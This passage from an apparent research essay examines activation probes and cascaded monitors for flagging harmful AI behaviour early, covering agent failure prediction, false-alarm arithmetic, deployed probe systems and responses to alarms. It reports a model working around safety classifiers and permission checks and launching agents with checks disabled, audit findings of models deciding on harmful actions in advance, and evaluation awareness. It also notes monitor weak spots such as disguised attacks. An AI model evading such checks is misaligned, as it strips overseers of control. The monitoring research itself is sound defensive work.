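This supports the premise that activations add information beyond the text, but less strongly than the headline comparison suggests. The probe was trained on labelled examples from the model it monitored, whereas GPT-4.1-nano had only instructions. ModernBERT, a small language model that Chan and colleagues trained on the text of the traces, is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the probe. But for two other reasoning models, a text classifier matched or beat the probe on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (53.2 to the probe's 52.7 for one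 model and 61.1 to 54.2 for the other). The probe's advantage therefore depends on the model, the measure and the text monitor.

The probe also gave some information about the final answer before the trace was complete. Its F1 rose roughly linearly, from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half of the trace for a reliable prediction, though a linear rise would put F1 at only about 63 to 65 by that point. The starting score of 50 is well above the baseline of 27, so the request already contains much of the signal.

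Chan and colleagues found that probes trained on complete traces predicted later answers better than probes trained specifically to look ahead. They suggest that models often decide early whether to comply. The probes may instead be detecting which requests usually lead to refusals. Comparing runs on the same request would test this.

### Failures a few steps ahead

For agents, lead time is naturally measured in steps. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes a linear probe on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The probe predicted whether a run would fail three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, far better than a baseline that used the agent's behaviour.

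Failing runs might be longer, so a probe could predict failure from the step number alone. After a correction removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with the step number, the AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. A similar probe on Llama-3-8B scored 0.97 to 0.98. These checks make a trivial explanation less likely, although the activations could still encode the step number nonlinearly.

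The most realistic figures are lower, with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91 on two collections of runs with new random seeds and 0.88 to 0.90 on a separate part of the benchmark. That is still a strong result for a warning three steps ahead, but even a modest change of data lowered the AUC. The prediction target also differs from commitment, because a failing agent may have lost track of its task without settling on any plan.

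Mahato and Ren (2026) report a much larger drop in a robot study, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They monitored OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate on simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then used a probe to try to identify the last 15 steps before each failure.

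| Steps before failure, AUROC | Image partly covered | Camera jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Difference-of-means direction, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Disagreement between the robot's actions | 0.496 | – |

The probe was trained only on covered images, and its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when the researchers shifted the image instead. The difference-of-means direction's AUROC barely fell, but it was already low. The 0.972 is also inflated, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore describe it as evidence that the steps before a failure are separable in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

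The score also set off too many alarms when used as a warning. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from ordinary runs, the alarm went off an average of 3.32 times per run with unaltered images. Some of those alarms may have been right, since the robot failed 43% of its tasks even with unaltered images. But an operator who gets about three alarms per run, whether the run succeeds or fails, will soon stop responding to them.

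A probe's reading can change for reasons unrelated to how firmly the model is committed. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction in a model's activations can reverse during a conversation, which could turn a warning into an all-clear. Models under monitoring may also change in ways that alter what a probe reads.

### When harmful runs are rare

Benchmarks contain many failures, whereas harmful acts in ordinary use are rare. Suppose an agent completes a million runs, 100 of them harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful runs and 2% of the others.

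| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 19,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,088 |

Only about 1 alarm in 223 is genuine. In general, if π is the share of harmful runs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

This probe performs well by the usual standard. If it outputs only alarm or no alarm, its AUROC is 0.94. But for half of its alarms to be genuine, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.009%.

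A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports what the company found when it monitored its internal use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. The true rate could be higher, because this figure includes only the cases that the monitoring found.

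Checking an agent at every step makes a false alarm during a run more likely. If each step independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run of 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one. Real steps are not independent, but the robot results show the same effect. Alarms were active for only 2.6% of steps, yet a typical run had several.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 genuine and about 200 false alarms remain, so more than a quarter are genuine. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, because a second monitor that flags the same harmless runs would leave many more false alarms.

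### Probes on deployed models

Probes suit the first stage because they need little extra computation. They reuse activations that the model has already computed, while a separate monitor has to process the whole text again. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise interactions that could lead to significant harm. On real-world data, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with about a million times less computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more computationally intensive monitor.

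AI companies now use probes in this way. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has deployed probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probes read only the user's input, and the main difficulty was handling long inputs. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but a real prompt can contain a million tokens of code with a harmful request somewhere in it.

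| | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed disguised attacks | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging over a million tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage until it disappears. The selected probe instead computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This almost closed the gap on long prompts without any long training examples, so a better probe design can handle a known change of setting. The new design did not help with the disguised attacks, in which another model had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story.

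Kramár and colleagues then combined the two kinds of monitor. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and otherwise uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify it. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error are wide. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

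Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar system at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the system finally flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 closer checks and 500 flags. The final score for the exchanges that the probe passes on is

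z = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

Including the probe's score makes sense because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

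By September 2026, Anthropic was using a probe to screen all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 for cyber misuse. According to Anthropic, the probe passes suspicious traffic to a trained classifier, and the two together determine whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request on most interfaces.

These systems detect misuse by users and do not estimate how firmly the model holds a plan. Some don't try to predict harm before it appears. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to treat the harmless opening of an exchange as harmless, even if the exchange later became harmful. Otherwise, two exchanges with the same opening, only one of which turned harmful, would have pushed the probe towards a score of 50% for both. Their probe can stop an answer partway through, but it does so by recognising harmful content as it appears.

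So far, companies have looked for signs of a model's own decisions mainly in audits. For Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in words, then compared the descriptions with what the model had written. It mostly examined transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model. In some, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that it had decided beforehand. This is close to reading how committed the model was, but it was done after the fact, and such descriptions can contain invented details.

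The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, went through a similar audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that internal readings in 43% of the audit transcripts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An overseer would have the same difficulty with a live alarm that reported an internal state but not its likely effect.

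### Responding to an alarm

The lead time has to be long enough to confirm an alarm and act on it. Suppose a model writes a 4,000-token reasoning trace at 50 tokens per second, and a probe triggers an alarm halfway through. That leaves 40 seconds, which is enough for another model to check the trace but not for most human reviewers.

In many agent systems, however, the software that carries out the agent's actions can wait. It could hold the command to delete the backup until a check is complete, so a warning one step ahead would be early enough. Earlier warnings matter more when harm builds up over many steps that each look harmless, or when delay itself causes problems, as it does for a moving robot.

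Human review is the most flexible response to an alarm, but also the slowest. At five minutes each, reviewing the 20,088 alarms in the earlier example, 90 of which are genuine, would take about 1,670 hours. Reviewers who see only the text may also reject genuine alarms. In the study by Chan and colleagues, students were worse than the probe at predicting unsafe answers, and some reported that the work was mentally taxing. It is therefore best for people to review only the alarms that remain after an automated check.

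Sampling more takes fewer resources. The system can return the agent to the point before the alarm and have it propose a next action 20 times without carrying any out. If the agent proposes deleting the backup in 2 of the 20 attempts, the system can choose the more common action instead. Taking the most common answer also helped in Liu's study of medical questions. If the agent proposes the deletion 19 times, further sampling won't help, and someone has to find out why the agent keeps proposing it.

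Measuring commitment strength could help overseers decide how to respond to an alarm. Two agents planning to delete a backup could trigger alarms that indicate the same risk, even though one would drop its plan if reminded that the backup is the only copy and the other would go ahead. If a reading distinguished them, overseers could send the reminder to the first agent and refer the second to a reviewer. Repeated sampling alone can't distinguish them, because both agents might propose the deletion every time until they see the reminder.

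Deferral hands the task to another model or a person without checking whether the alarm is real. It is fast, and a false alarm only gives the user a somewhat worse answer, so it suits systems with many alarms. But the replacement has its own faults. When Anthropic audited Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, handing conversations to older models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because those models were less well aligned, though they were also less capable of giving dangerous help.
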